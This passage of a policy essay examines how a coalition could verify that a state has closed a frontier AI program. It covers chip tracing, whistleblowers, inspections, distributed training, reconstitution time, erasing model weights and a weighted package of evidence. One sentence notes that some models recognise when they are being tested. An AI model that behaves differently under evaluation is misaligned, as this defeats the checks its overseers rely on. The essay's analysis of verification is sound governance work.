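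### Following the equipment

Inspectors can also trace equipment from the factory to its destination. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this effective for new AI chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible because it would be too large and complex.

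Chips sold before tracking began are harder to find. Epoch could not match about 4.5 million of them to a named owner. About 1.1 million of these are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of them, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Suppliers of other specialised equipment could fill some of the gaps. A company that sold industrial chillers, transformers or high-speed network switches would know where it had delivered them, and inspectors could compare the addresses with the declared sites. The method resembles the use of foreign suppliers' serial numbers to find Iraq's centrifuges. It would work best for large sites, because a small one can use equipment that thousands of ordinary customers also buy.

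A procurement audit examines the same transactions from the buyer's side. Inspectors would check the accounts of ministries, state companies and trading firms for purchases of chips, construction work or electricity that the declaration didn't explain. The costs in the table suggest that a government would struggle to conceal $3 billion of chips from auditors with full access to its books, but could hide $3 million of them in a university's equipment budget. No published study estimates how often either kind of audit would find a hidden AI site.

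### People who know about the site

Building and running a hidden site takes people and money, so governments could search intercepted communications and financial records for unexplained hiring or chip purchases, and recruit informants among people close to the work. Financial intelligence might also reveal that the state was renting chips abroad, which no search of its own territory could find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that human intelligence could be ready for this purpose within a year.

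Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protected such monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's national technical means. Even so, he considers AI research harder to detect than historical weapons programs because it leaves little physical trace apart from its chips and data centres. Intelligence is also hard to share because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, third parties cannot easily verify what an intelligence service claims to know. Smaller members of a coalition would have to trust a larger member's claims, and the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes showed that such claims can be badly wrong.

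Inspectors could interview engineers who claim to have left AI, asking where they work now, who pays them and what they do all day, then check the answers against tax records and what other engineers say. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. But an engineer is unlikely to expose a secret government project while an official from that government is listening.

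Polygraphs would not reliably identify researchers working on a hidden project. Scher cites the US National Research Council's finding that scientists have not established polygraphs as a reliable screening tool, though he thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if inspectors screened 30,000 researchers, 50 of whom worked on a hidden project, a test that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 5% of honest people would flag 40 guilty researchers and about 1,500 innocent ones. Any screening test has this problem when very few of the people tested are guilty.

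A whistleblower can tell inspectors about a site they had no reason to suspect. Scher proposes secure and anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum that covers the informant's family. He models the rewards on a US program for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum matters more here because the informant may be accusing a government that can imprison their relatives.

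The chance that somebody reports a project grows with the number of people who know about it. If each of n people independently has a probability r of reporting it in a given year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r, the chance that any one person exposes the project in a given year, is 0.1%, a project known to 100 people has about a 10% chance of exposure each year, and one known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance. But nobody has measured r for a secret AI project. If careful vetting and fear reduced it to 0.001%, even a project known to 10,000 people would have only a 10% chance of exposure each year. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but people who work together may share loyalties.

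Rewards and asylum would attract false reports as well as true ones, so the inspectorate would need a way to close cases it had investigated. Otherwise it could end up like the inspectors in Iraq, whom critics blamed for not digging up every graveyard.

### Inspections at short notice

Once a tip or an image points to a building, inspectors have to get inside to clear it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher confirms that no member has ever demanded one. One likely reason is that the accusing state risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal how it got its information.

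MIRI's summary of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections modelled on that convention. They would need approval from an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China and govern by unanimous consent. Read literally, these rules would let either country block an inspection of itself. The draft also forbids members to interfere with verification and commits both countries to gathering their own intelligence, so a veto would at least be conspicuous.

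Random inspections would not require an accusation, but they are a poor way to find one hidden site. A thousand random visits among a million similar buildings would have a 0.1% chance of reaching it. They would work better against a project spread over many places. If 10,000 of the million buildings contained part of the project, 299 random visits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

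### How large could a hidden project be?

Several estimates from 2026 appear to disagree, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Hidden sites that a search could not rule out if a state actively concealed them |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About a million chips | Chips worldwide that tracing might leave unaccounted for |
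| AI Futures Project | 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% interval), with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents | What China could divert in the year before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence |

The AI Futures estimate is part of Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 that the group released in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The figures come from a technical supplement quoted in the discussion below *Additional research for Plan A*. Since 1.5 million is 1.4% of about 107 million, AI Futures must be assuming that the world will have at least five times as much AI computing as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten use present-day numbers, so the estimates are closer than they look.

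Another difference is that AI Futures counts what a state could divert, before allowing for the chance of later discovery, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask what a search could miss. At Epoch's 2025 ratio, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, so a single site housing them all would be a prominent target for satellites. Newer chips will need less power for the same computing, but a diverted stock of this size would still be much harder to operate in secret than to acquire.

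An undetected project with 1.5 million H100s could complete a training run the size of Astra's in about 20 days. But *Introducing Plan A* reports AI Futures' calculation that the 1.5% of chips left untraced would take more than a decade to give a cheating state a decisive strategic advantage. The calculation estimates how long the coalition could miss the project before it became decisive, and does not predict when anyone would discover it.

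The estimate of a decade depends on what other projects are doing. In discussing it, someone defending Plan A argued that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing does not. The plan therefore lets monitored computing grow while tightly limiting algorithmic progress, so that a hidden project falls behind the monitored ones. A reader asked in response what would stop a hidden project from recreating the forbidden algorithms itself. If it could, it would fall behind less than the plan assumes. Under a complete halt, such as the one MIRI wants, the monitored projects would stand still and a hidden one could catch up, so the same amount of concealed computing would be more dangerous than under Plan A. AI Futures acknowledges that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remains.

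There are fewer estimates of how long a project could stay hidden. The nuclear cases are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that discovery can be slow. Iran's undeclared program had been over for more than 15 years when inspectors reached the three locations.

### Many small sites

Satellite searches rely on a training run happening at one large site. If many small groups of chips could train a model together over ordinary networks, each site might look unremarkable.

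The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 tries to prevent hidden training by requiring states to bring any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. It counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together over a network. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite or a utility to notice. Inspectors would therefore depend on tracing chips from the factory and collecting nearly all existing ones when the treaty began, rather than on searching for buildings.

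MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the draft's original wording did not deal adequately with distributed training. The draft prohibited it, but the registration threshold was based only on computing speed, which left too much room for small unregistered sites. Under the April 2026 revision, a cluster must also register if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory is a useful second measure of what a site can do because it has to hold the model and the intermediate results of its training.

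MIRI claims that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across unregistered sites and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments on distributed training to sizes that nobody has tried. The post summarises a report that had not yet been published, so outsiders could not yet examine its assumptions. A training method that scaled better than those in the published experiments would reduce the effect.

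Dispersal also creates more opportunities for detection. MIRI expects a network of this kind to need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to install and maintain equipment at each one. More people would know that something unusual was happening, and a random inspection would be more likely to reach part of the network. MIRI concludes that the network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That is plausible if the initial search has already located almost all chips, but less so if it missed many. Inspectors who found one small site would still have to link it to others, through traffic records, purchases or the people who maintained it, to prove that a network existed.

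### When the runs stop but the research continues

A state might close its large data centres, the part of its program that inspectors could see most easily, but keep its algorithm researchers at work. It could truthfully say that it no longer trained frontier models, but it would not have abandoned its program if the research was meant to improve future frontier runs. It would still have the staff, the code and a growing store of methods.

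Deciding which research to restrict is harder. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. According to MIRI's summary, the draft treaty would restrict research on distributed training, more efficient AI chips and methods that would greatly increase general capabilities, among other subjects, but permit narrow work such as medical diagnosis. The coalition could monitor some restricted research and ban the rest. In a paper he presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Scher does not settle which research a ban should cover, but asks how inspectors could verify one whatever its scope.

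He lists 28 mechanisms. Eight concern covert projects, including the whistleblower channels, interviews and inspections described above. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as former frontier developers. Five are for examining how known chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

Scher considers whistleblower programs, interviews, traditional intelligence and signed statements straightforward to introduce. Five or more employees from different parts of an organisation would regularly sign statements that no restricted research was under way. The statements cost little and give each signatory a personal reason to ask questions, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary. Inspectors could also work full-time inside laboratories, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done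 at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Some of the methods he finds most useful for declared organisations still need development. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, which would protect the laboratory's other secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the laboratory submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the system. Another system could monitor what users ask AI models to do, since a capable model can carry out research itself. Like other checks on chip use, this monitoring would need to cover nearly all relevant chips.

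Inspectors could also look for the results of secret research, which is a more indirect check. They could review permitted training runs for unpublished, undeclared methods. This could catch a researcher who developed an idea on a small hidden cluster and then needed a large monitored one to use it, though it would miss work that never left hidden sites. Inspectors could also test a state's models for improvements that its declared computing and methods do not explain. An unexplained improvement would justify questions but would not prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict well how computing and data will affect a model's abilities. Some models also recognise when someone is testing them.

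Criminal penalties might deter many people. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate applies more to companies and academics than to a government that secretly continues its own program, since that government would decide whom to prosecute.

AI could weaken the methods that are ready today. Interviews and whistleblowers work because research needs people who might talk. If AI systems take over most of the research, a hidden project will need chips but only a few trusted staff. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can monitor only the systems they know about.

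### The cost to science and civil liberties

These checks would burden many people who had never trained a frontier model. A definition broad enough to include every software engineer and AI chip company employee would cover tens of millions of people, according to Scher, far more than matter to frontier development. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI, so academic groups would be close to the threshold.

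Some researchers would have to submit their plans before starting and their results before publishing. American scientists already seek approval for experiments on people, including clinical trials, but computer scientists often share code while a project is in progress. Reviewers would also have to predict what an idea might lead to, which is difficult even for the person who had it. They would probably delay some harmless work and approve some that later proved important to frontier training.

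Other mechanisms would affect researchers' daily lives, including monitoring software on work computers, secure rooms where personal phones are forbidden, and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that inspections might expose secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly warns that verification could concentrate information and power. Where courts are weak, a government could label a critic's work as restricted research and use the treaty to justify searching his computer.

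Scher suggests requiring an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, to approve searches. Automated reviews could also report only suspected violations, and human inspectors would see the underlying material only when necessary. These safeguards would slow inspectors down, so a state with something to hide would have reason to ask for more of them. Whistleblower channels are among the least intrusive options because they do not require monitoring researchers who have done nothing suspicious.

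The draft treaty also cites the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the center gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work as an alternative to weapons development. A similar program for AI researchers would cost money, but it would give them a reason to stay in touch with the inspectorate, which could then more easily notice if a group of them suddenly left.

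## How quickly could a closed program be restarted?

Suppose inspectors visit two states on the same day. In the first, 100,000 AI chips sit idle in a data centre that still has its power connection, and the engineers who ran them work across the road. In the second, a last frontier run is finishing and a ship is waiting to take the chips abroad. Only the first state has stopped training, but it could start a frontier run within days, whereas the second would need months or years once its chips had left.

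A coalition may care more about this delay, the reconstitution time, than about whether a run is under way today, because detecting a restart is useful only if other governments can still respond. Gan gives the condition for a paused leader whose rival secretly restarts:

time to detect the restart + time to respond < time the rival needs to catch up

In his example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 over the first year of a mutual pause. An inspectorate that took ten months to detect a restart would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. A long reconstitution time gives the inspectorate more warning, because the state has to rebuild before it can start catching up, and outsiders may notice the purchases and construction.

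How quickly the coalition itself can restart also matters. If it plans to respond by resuming training, members that have dismantled their programs as thoroughly as the applicant cannot respond quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are around seven months ahead of China's. If a country with that lead needed a year to restart, it could lose the lead before its first new run began, so it has reason to resist the measures that would reassure everyone else.

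### The slowest part sets the pace

To restart, a state needs chips, buildings with enough power, training data, code and skilled staff. It can work on most of these at the same time, so restarting takes roughly as long as the slowest of them. If new chips take a year to arrive, the restart takes at least a year whether the engineers need one month or six to rewrite their software. The state can train a new model without the old model's weights, but having them can save time on other parts of the work.

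Chips are usually the best thing to remove, because inspectors can confirm that they are gone and replacing them takes about three months even with a willing seller. In an example from Gan's model, a rival would catch up with the leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power.

Buildings can take longer if the state has to start from bare ground. The sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, and the shortest time is xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. A smaller site can be ready sooner, and 100,000 H100s need far less than a gigawatt. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months. He therefore recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an agreement, so that members would be free to respond by the time an outsider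 finished such a site.

Most of these figures come from American companies that built openly, and a state under suspicion would probably take longer. But a state that keeps its buildings, substations and cooling plant has no construction to do, and can restart as soon as it gets chips.

How much the state has to rebuild also depends on what others have done in the meantime. Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a state that returned after 20 months would need four times as much capacity to match the leader's site as when it stopped. If everyone had paused, it would only have to match the models that existed when the pause began.

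Under a general pause, waiting can even help a state that keeps its chips for permitted work and continues to buy more. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares such accumulated computing power to dry tinder. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a training run that would have taken 300 days would take 75 if started a year later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) similarly finds that a lab resuming after a pause passes later milestones faster than if it had never stopped.

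Plan A would destroy any computing capacity added since the agreement if the deal broke down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes one method, a kill switch that the rival controls. This would make a program take longer to restart when the coalition needed the time, but each government would have to give its rival the power to destroy data centres on which its economy might depend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses the possibility of chips that could not run prohibited work. These would be less drastic and would also cover undeclared sites, but they would first have to be secure against the state that owned them.

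Data and code are harder to remove than chips. Much training text is public, but if a state deleted its data, it would lose the collections its staff had cleaned or paid for and its reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with software that scores attempts at them). Engineers who had already written training code could probably write it faster the second time. Even newcomers could start from published methods, which Scher estimates are perhaps several months behind the frontier.

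| Part of the program | Can inspectors confirm that it is gone? | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, for every chip they know about | About three months with a willing seller, possibly years without one |
| Power and buildings | Yes, on site and by satellite | About four months for the fastest site so far, 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt |
| Training data | Only for copies they know about | No published estimate |
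| Code | Only for copies they know about | No published estimate |
| Weights | Only for copies they know about | The length of a new training run |
| Skilled staff | They can confirm new jobs, but not what people remember | No published estimate, but probably short if former staff live nearby |

### Erasing a model

A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, so a copy fits on one portable drive. Before the state deletes the model, inspectors have to check that it is the right one, since the state could erase an early checkpoint and keep the finished version. They could run the file and compare its answers with those customers had received. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that would occasionally record whatever part of the model is in their memory, either as a short hash or as a full copy stored elsewhere. Inspectors could compare the file with those records,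 but Scher and Thiergart expect the method to take one to five years to develop.

A proof of secure erasure can then show that a particular device no longer holds the file. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory and asks for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it from its own memory has no room left for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) similarly defines erasure as requiring that, at some point during the exchange, the device's entire writable memory match data that the inspector holds.

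The device could cheat if it had more memory than the inspector knew about. It could also pass the random data to a second machine, keep the model, and fetch the data when the inspector asked for it. Most earlier methods therefore assumed that the device had no outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that are secure as long as the device's connection to the second machine is relatively slow. The inspector times the replies, and data fetched from the second machine arrives too late.

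Memory-erasure protocols may not suit a data centre. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several and finds that one erases all the memory and has a formal security proof, but needs so much computation that it might be practical only for devices with little memory. Another is faster but erases only a small fraction. Inspectors who can enter the building have simpler options. They can disconnect the drives, fill them with random data and read it back, or shred them.

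None of this rules out another copy. A model that customers have used will have been on many servers and probably in backups, and an employee may have taken a copy home. Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand attacks by well-resourced states, so a foreign intelligence service may have a copy too. Even an honest government therefore cannot promise that every copy is gone. Inspectors in Libya could not rule out other copies of the bomb drawings either.

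A state with a second copy loses nothing by erasing the first in front of witnesses, so a cheating state would agree to do it almost as readily as an honest one. In the earlier odds calculation, the deletion would leave the odds of cheating almost unchanged. It is therefore not evidence that the program has ended, though it is still worth doing because fewer copies mean fewer chances of theft.

### What a hidden copy would be worth

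A hidden model may lose its advantage quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On this measure, a state that hid a frontier model would have a better model than the public could download for about four months.

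The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. But the comparison may overstate the gap, because people running private tests may use outside providers whose versions of the open models perform worse.

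Either figure is reassuring only while other developers keep improving their models and publishing the weights. If a treaty halted frontier training and restricted publication, public models might never catch up, and a hidden copy would keep its value. A coalition with an active joint project has less to fear from a hidden copy, because its own models would soon be better.

A retained model can also help rebuild a program. The state could continue reinforcement learning from the old weights instead of repeating pre-training, and use the model to write code and training data for its successor. If the model were capable enough at research, it might replace some of the staff. A state that had sent its researchers away but kept such a model could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

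Running one copy of a model would take few chips. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. To prevent such models from being built, Scher suggests that a treaty might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and cap its scores on tests of AI research. He acknowledges that testers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

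The coalition should ask whether a hidden copy of an existing model could do research that downloadable models cannot. If not, searching for it would be a poor use of the inspectors' time.

### Keeping the evidence without keeping the program

Destroying code, weights and logs slows a restart and prevents leaks, but it also removes evidence that the declaration was complete. Kelley's first lesson from the nuclear cases is not to destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. He also recommends removing nuclear material from the country as quickly and safely as possible, before the longer task of checking the declaration. A state can do both with uranium, because inspectors can still measure it after it has left. But if the state removes a file by deleting it, inspectors can no longer analyse it.

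Most records would be of little use for training a model. Serial numbers, invoices, power readings and job logs show what the program did but reveal little about its methods, so the state can keep them indefinitely and store copies abroad. The weights, training code and specialised data are more difficult, because inspectors need them to repeat parts of a training run, but they would also be the most useful records to a restarted program.

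| Arrangement | What inspectors could still check later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, then destruction | Only the results of the original analysis | Nobody can go back to answer a new question |
| Keeping only hashes | Whether a file that turns up later matches a declared one | Inspectors cannot repeat any training |
| Sealed archive held by the state | Everything, if the state allows it | The state can break the seals and use the files |
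| Joint custody | Everything, if enough of the holders agree | Holders can lose their keys or join together to misuse them |

Analyzing records before destroying them works only if inspectors know in advance what to ask. In South Africa, inspectors wanted the archive kept for three months. Three months would have been too short in Libya, where the IAEA first saw the microfiches with designs for nuclear facilities three years after Libya gave up its program.

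Hashes are safe to keep. If a smuggled drive turned up in 2030, inspectors could use them to check whether it held an exact copy of a model the state claimed to have erased, but a slightly altered copy would not match. A hash also cannot replace the original data, so the design by Cankaya and colleagues relies on the state to keep its network traffic. For future models, signed certificates from the chips would preserve more information, because they would record which code and data produced a model even after the model was gone.

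For joint custody, the state would encrypt the files and divide the key among several governments, using a technique called secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government receives a different point on that line. Any two governments can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves can raise the number of governments needed to three or more.

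The coalition would have to choose carefully how many shares are needed to open the archive. Suppose five governments hold shares and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its share while the archive exists. If all five are needed, there is a 41% chance that nobody will be able to open it. If any three are enough, the chance falls below 1%, but three governments could then read the files without the state's consent. Giving the state a veto would prevent this but would also let the state block an investigation.

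The right arrangement depends on whether frontier models are still improving. If they are, an archive of a model's weights is most dangerous when the model is new. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief would gain little from stealing the old weights, and the coalition could keep them in case questions arise later. If frontier training has stopped everywhere, the archive stays dangerous, so it is better to analyze the weights promptly and then erase them, while keeping the hashes permanently.

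### What the researchers know

Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure. An engineer who knows which of 20 training methods worked can pass that on in one conversation and save a new team from testing the other 19. Scher cites the American "born secret" rule, which classifies nuclear weapon design information by default, as a precedent for restricting ideas. Engineers would still know the methods under such a rule, though they could be punished for sharing them.

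The state could give the inspectorate a register of former staff, which inspectors could compare with payrolls, building access records and author lists on published papers. The register would help inspectors notice if 40 people who had worked on the same model all joined an obscure new company, though it would not by itself lengthen reconstitution time. Scher would also have inspectors tell former staff about the rules, the penalties and how to report a violation, which would be relatively cheap.

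New jobs would give researchers a reason to stay out of a secret program. Permitted work, such as medical AI, would use many of their skills but also keep those skills in practice. Researchers who left AI altogether would gradually fall behind if the field continued to advance, but under a general halt their knowledge would stay current for longer. The state could not reasonably force researchers who had done nothing wrong to leave the field, or forbid them to emigrate.

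Moving them into the joint project would put them among colleagues from other countries who would see their work every day. The coalition would benefit from their skills, but they would also learn the project's latest methods and could take them home. Gan's model suggests how much this might matter. In its simplest form, a rival catches up with a halted leader in:

time to catch up = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

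In this model, a rival closes the gap in capability through its own research and by learning from the leader, which removes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the rival starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, that share is about 13%, and about 80% of the rival's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. If the share were half as large, catching up would take about 16 months, and if the rival learned nothing from the leader, it would take more than 29. The inputs are assumptions, but the results suggest that access to a leading project could help a restarting state more than its researchers' memories of the old one.

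The joint project could let each researcher see only part of its work, but that would make them less useful. A coalition that admits these researchers should probably assume that their government could learn most of what they know, and rely on the lack of chips to slow a restart.

### Applying South Africa's test for "destroyed"

In 1993, one ground on which the IAEA's team accepted a weapon component as destroyed was that restoring it would be neither faster nor cheaper than making a new one. Shredding an AI chip meets this standard, but unplugging it or wiping a server's software does not. South Africa said it had made its computerised weapons-testing equipment useless by destroying the specific software. That may have been true of unusual software with no backup, but a data centre can reinstall its programs from another copy.

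Emptying a data centre is not enough either, because its power connection and cooling would save a new program time. If the state also removed the transformers and chillers, inspectors would have to judge whether the remaining building was worth using, as inspectors did for the Kalahari test shafts.

A model passes the test if every copy has been overwritten, because the state would then have to train it again. Inspectors can confirm that the drives they examine have been overwritten, but not that all copies have been, and the same is true of data and code. The test does not make sense for researchers.

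It also has a weakness that matters more for AI than for bomb casings. The better a state is at making new things, the more easily its old ones count as destroyed. Suppose engineers could recover a deleted training program in two months or write a new one in one month. The old program would count as destroyed, although the state could have a new one within a month.

The coalition therefore needs a separate standard for the program as a whole, such as a reconstitution time of at least a year. Current figures suggest that the state could meet this standard by giving up its chips, as long as suppliers would not replace them. If the state could buy or make more chips within months, it would also have to give up its large power and cooling systems. The coalition would then have to watch for new construction, because the fastest builders have needed only about four months.

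## What evidence and what terms would persuade a skeptical coalition?

Someone has to set a standard such as a one-year reconstitution time, but as of late November 2026 no coalition exists to do it. The two governments whose agreement would matter most have agreed only to talk.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Different names are harmless for a series of meetings, but a treaty that banned frontier training would need one definition in both languages.

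In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side has committed to slowing development. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has an obvious way to check whether the other is keeping that promise.

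Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, had already suggested that September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

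Six American companies signed an accord at the White House in September, which Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes as voluntary, with no formal enforcement mechanism. The companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, according to Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The column proposes a second accord in which companies would use at least 75% of their computing to serve users, with the same evaluators checking. This would limit training less than the 75% figure suggests, because generating text for reinforcement learning looks the same as serving a customer. A foreign government would also want a say in choosing the evaluators. Still, laboratory staff who were used to having outsiders on site would find an international inspectorate less of a shock.

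Some people want to go further. More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories have signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Companies could do this safely only with tools to tell whether their rivals were slowing down too. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents. Miotti (2026) wants an outright ban on superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. But neither the dialogue nor the accord offers a state a place in a joint project in return for closing its program, so anybody drafting such terms has to start from the nuclear cases and researchers' proposals.

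### A package of evidence

The table applies the earlier odds calculation to six kinds of evidence. The skeptic again starts at odds of 9 and accepts the state's claim once the odds fall below 0.05. The ratios are invented, and the ranking is inferred from the nuclear cases. The last column separates what inspectors have done before from what researchers have only proposed.

| Evidence | Likelihood from a cheating state, relative to an honest one | Skeptic's odds afterwards | What it could miss | Precedent or proposal |
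|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the chips, matched to makers' records | 1/3 | 3 | Chips bought through intermediaries | Precedent in Libya's centrifuges; proposed for chips |
| Disclosure of important things the coalition did not know | 1/4 | 0.75 | A bigger secret behind the one revealed | Precedent in Libya's weapon drawings |
| Access to any site at short notice, with nothing found | 0.4 | 0.30 | Small sites that nobody thinks of visiting | Precedent in South Africa and Iraq; proposed in a draft AI treaty |
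| Protected interviews, with nothing found | 0.5 | 0.15 | Projects with a few loyal staff | Precedent for interviews; asylum for informants proposed |
| A full history of the program, with records that add up | 0.5 | 0.075 | Computing that never entered the records | Precedent in South Africa's uranium; proposed for computing |
| Two more years without a violation | 0.6 | 0.045 | A state that is waiting | Precedent in South Africa |

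On these numbers the skeptic needs all six items. A neutral observer, starting from odds of 1, would accept the state after three.

Removing the state's main stock of chips comes first, although disclosure has the better ratio, because removal also limits the harm the state can do if it is cheating. If that made a wrong admission only five times as bad as a wrong refusal, instead of twenty times, the skeptic's threshold would rise from 0.05 to 0.2, and the interviews would be enough to meet it.

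Someone has to take what the state gives up. Kelley recalls that the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994 without criticism, but that inspectors struggled to remove such material from Iraq in 1993 because environmental groups in France and Russia objected to importing what they called nuclear waste. AI chips would create the opposite problem, since every coalition member would want them. If the members divided the chips among themselves, the state might suspect that this had been their purpose all along. Destroying the chips or storing them in a neutral country would avoid that suspicion.

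Monitored conversion is a poor substitute. A cheating state would agree to it much more readily because it would keep its chips. This raises the ratio from 1/3 to 0.7, so the skeptic's odds after the whole list are about 0.09, still above the threshold of 0.05. Conversion also hardly reduces the potential damage.

For AI, a secret worth disclosing might be an unreleased model, a stock of chips bought through front companies, or weights stolen from a foreign laboratory. The timing of disclosure also matters. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) uses South African government papers to show that the country's leaders planned and carried out a strategy between 1989 and 1993 to hide their past weapons work from the IAEA. The most successful of the three nuclear cases therefore began with concealment, and de Klerk's speech was less spontaneous than it looked.

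An inspectorate can lose a right of access by not using it. In theory the IAEA can demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious place, but Kelley writes that it has forfeited this right by leaving it unused for about 50 years, apart from minor exceptions in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. A demand could set off a major crisis, so the agency instead asks for informal "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary. An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by making a fixed number of short-notice visits every year from the start. A visit would then not imply an accusation, and inspectors could follow up a tip without revealing that they had received one.

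Interviews are valuable mainly because they can fail for different reasons than searches do. The historical declaration is weaker evidence than its size suggests, since a state can prepare a consistent false one, but it is still useful because findings from every other method can contradict it. A record of no suspicious activity over time ranks last because a cheating state can easily wait.

The table also assumes that the items fail independently. But a project with a few hundred chips, bought before anybody tracked them and run by a dozen trusted people on a military base, might pass all six tests as easily as an honest state. If s is the share of possible hidden programs that would do so, the skeptic's odds that a hidden program exists cannot fall below 9 × s, however much evidence arrives. Getting the odds below 0.05 requires s to be under about one in 180 for the skeptic and under one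 in 20 for the neutral observer.

### The assurance dilemma

Even an honest state may refuse to provide this evidence if it expects to suffer for doing so. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will make the pressure stop. Pauly calls the difficulty of persuading the target the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a government's threat more credible tend to make its promise of relief less credible.

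The variables he lists fit into a simple inequality. Let d be the probability of punishment if the state defies the demand, c the probability of punishment even if it complies, P the harm that punishment would do and S the value of what the state would give up. It complies when:

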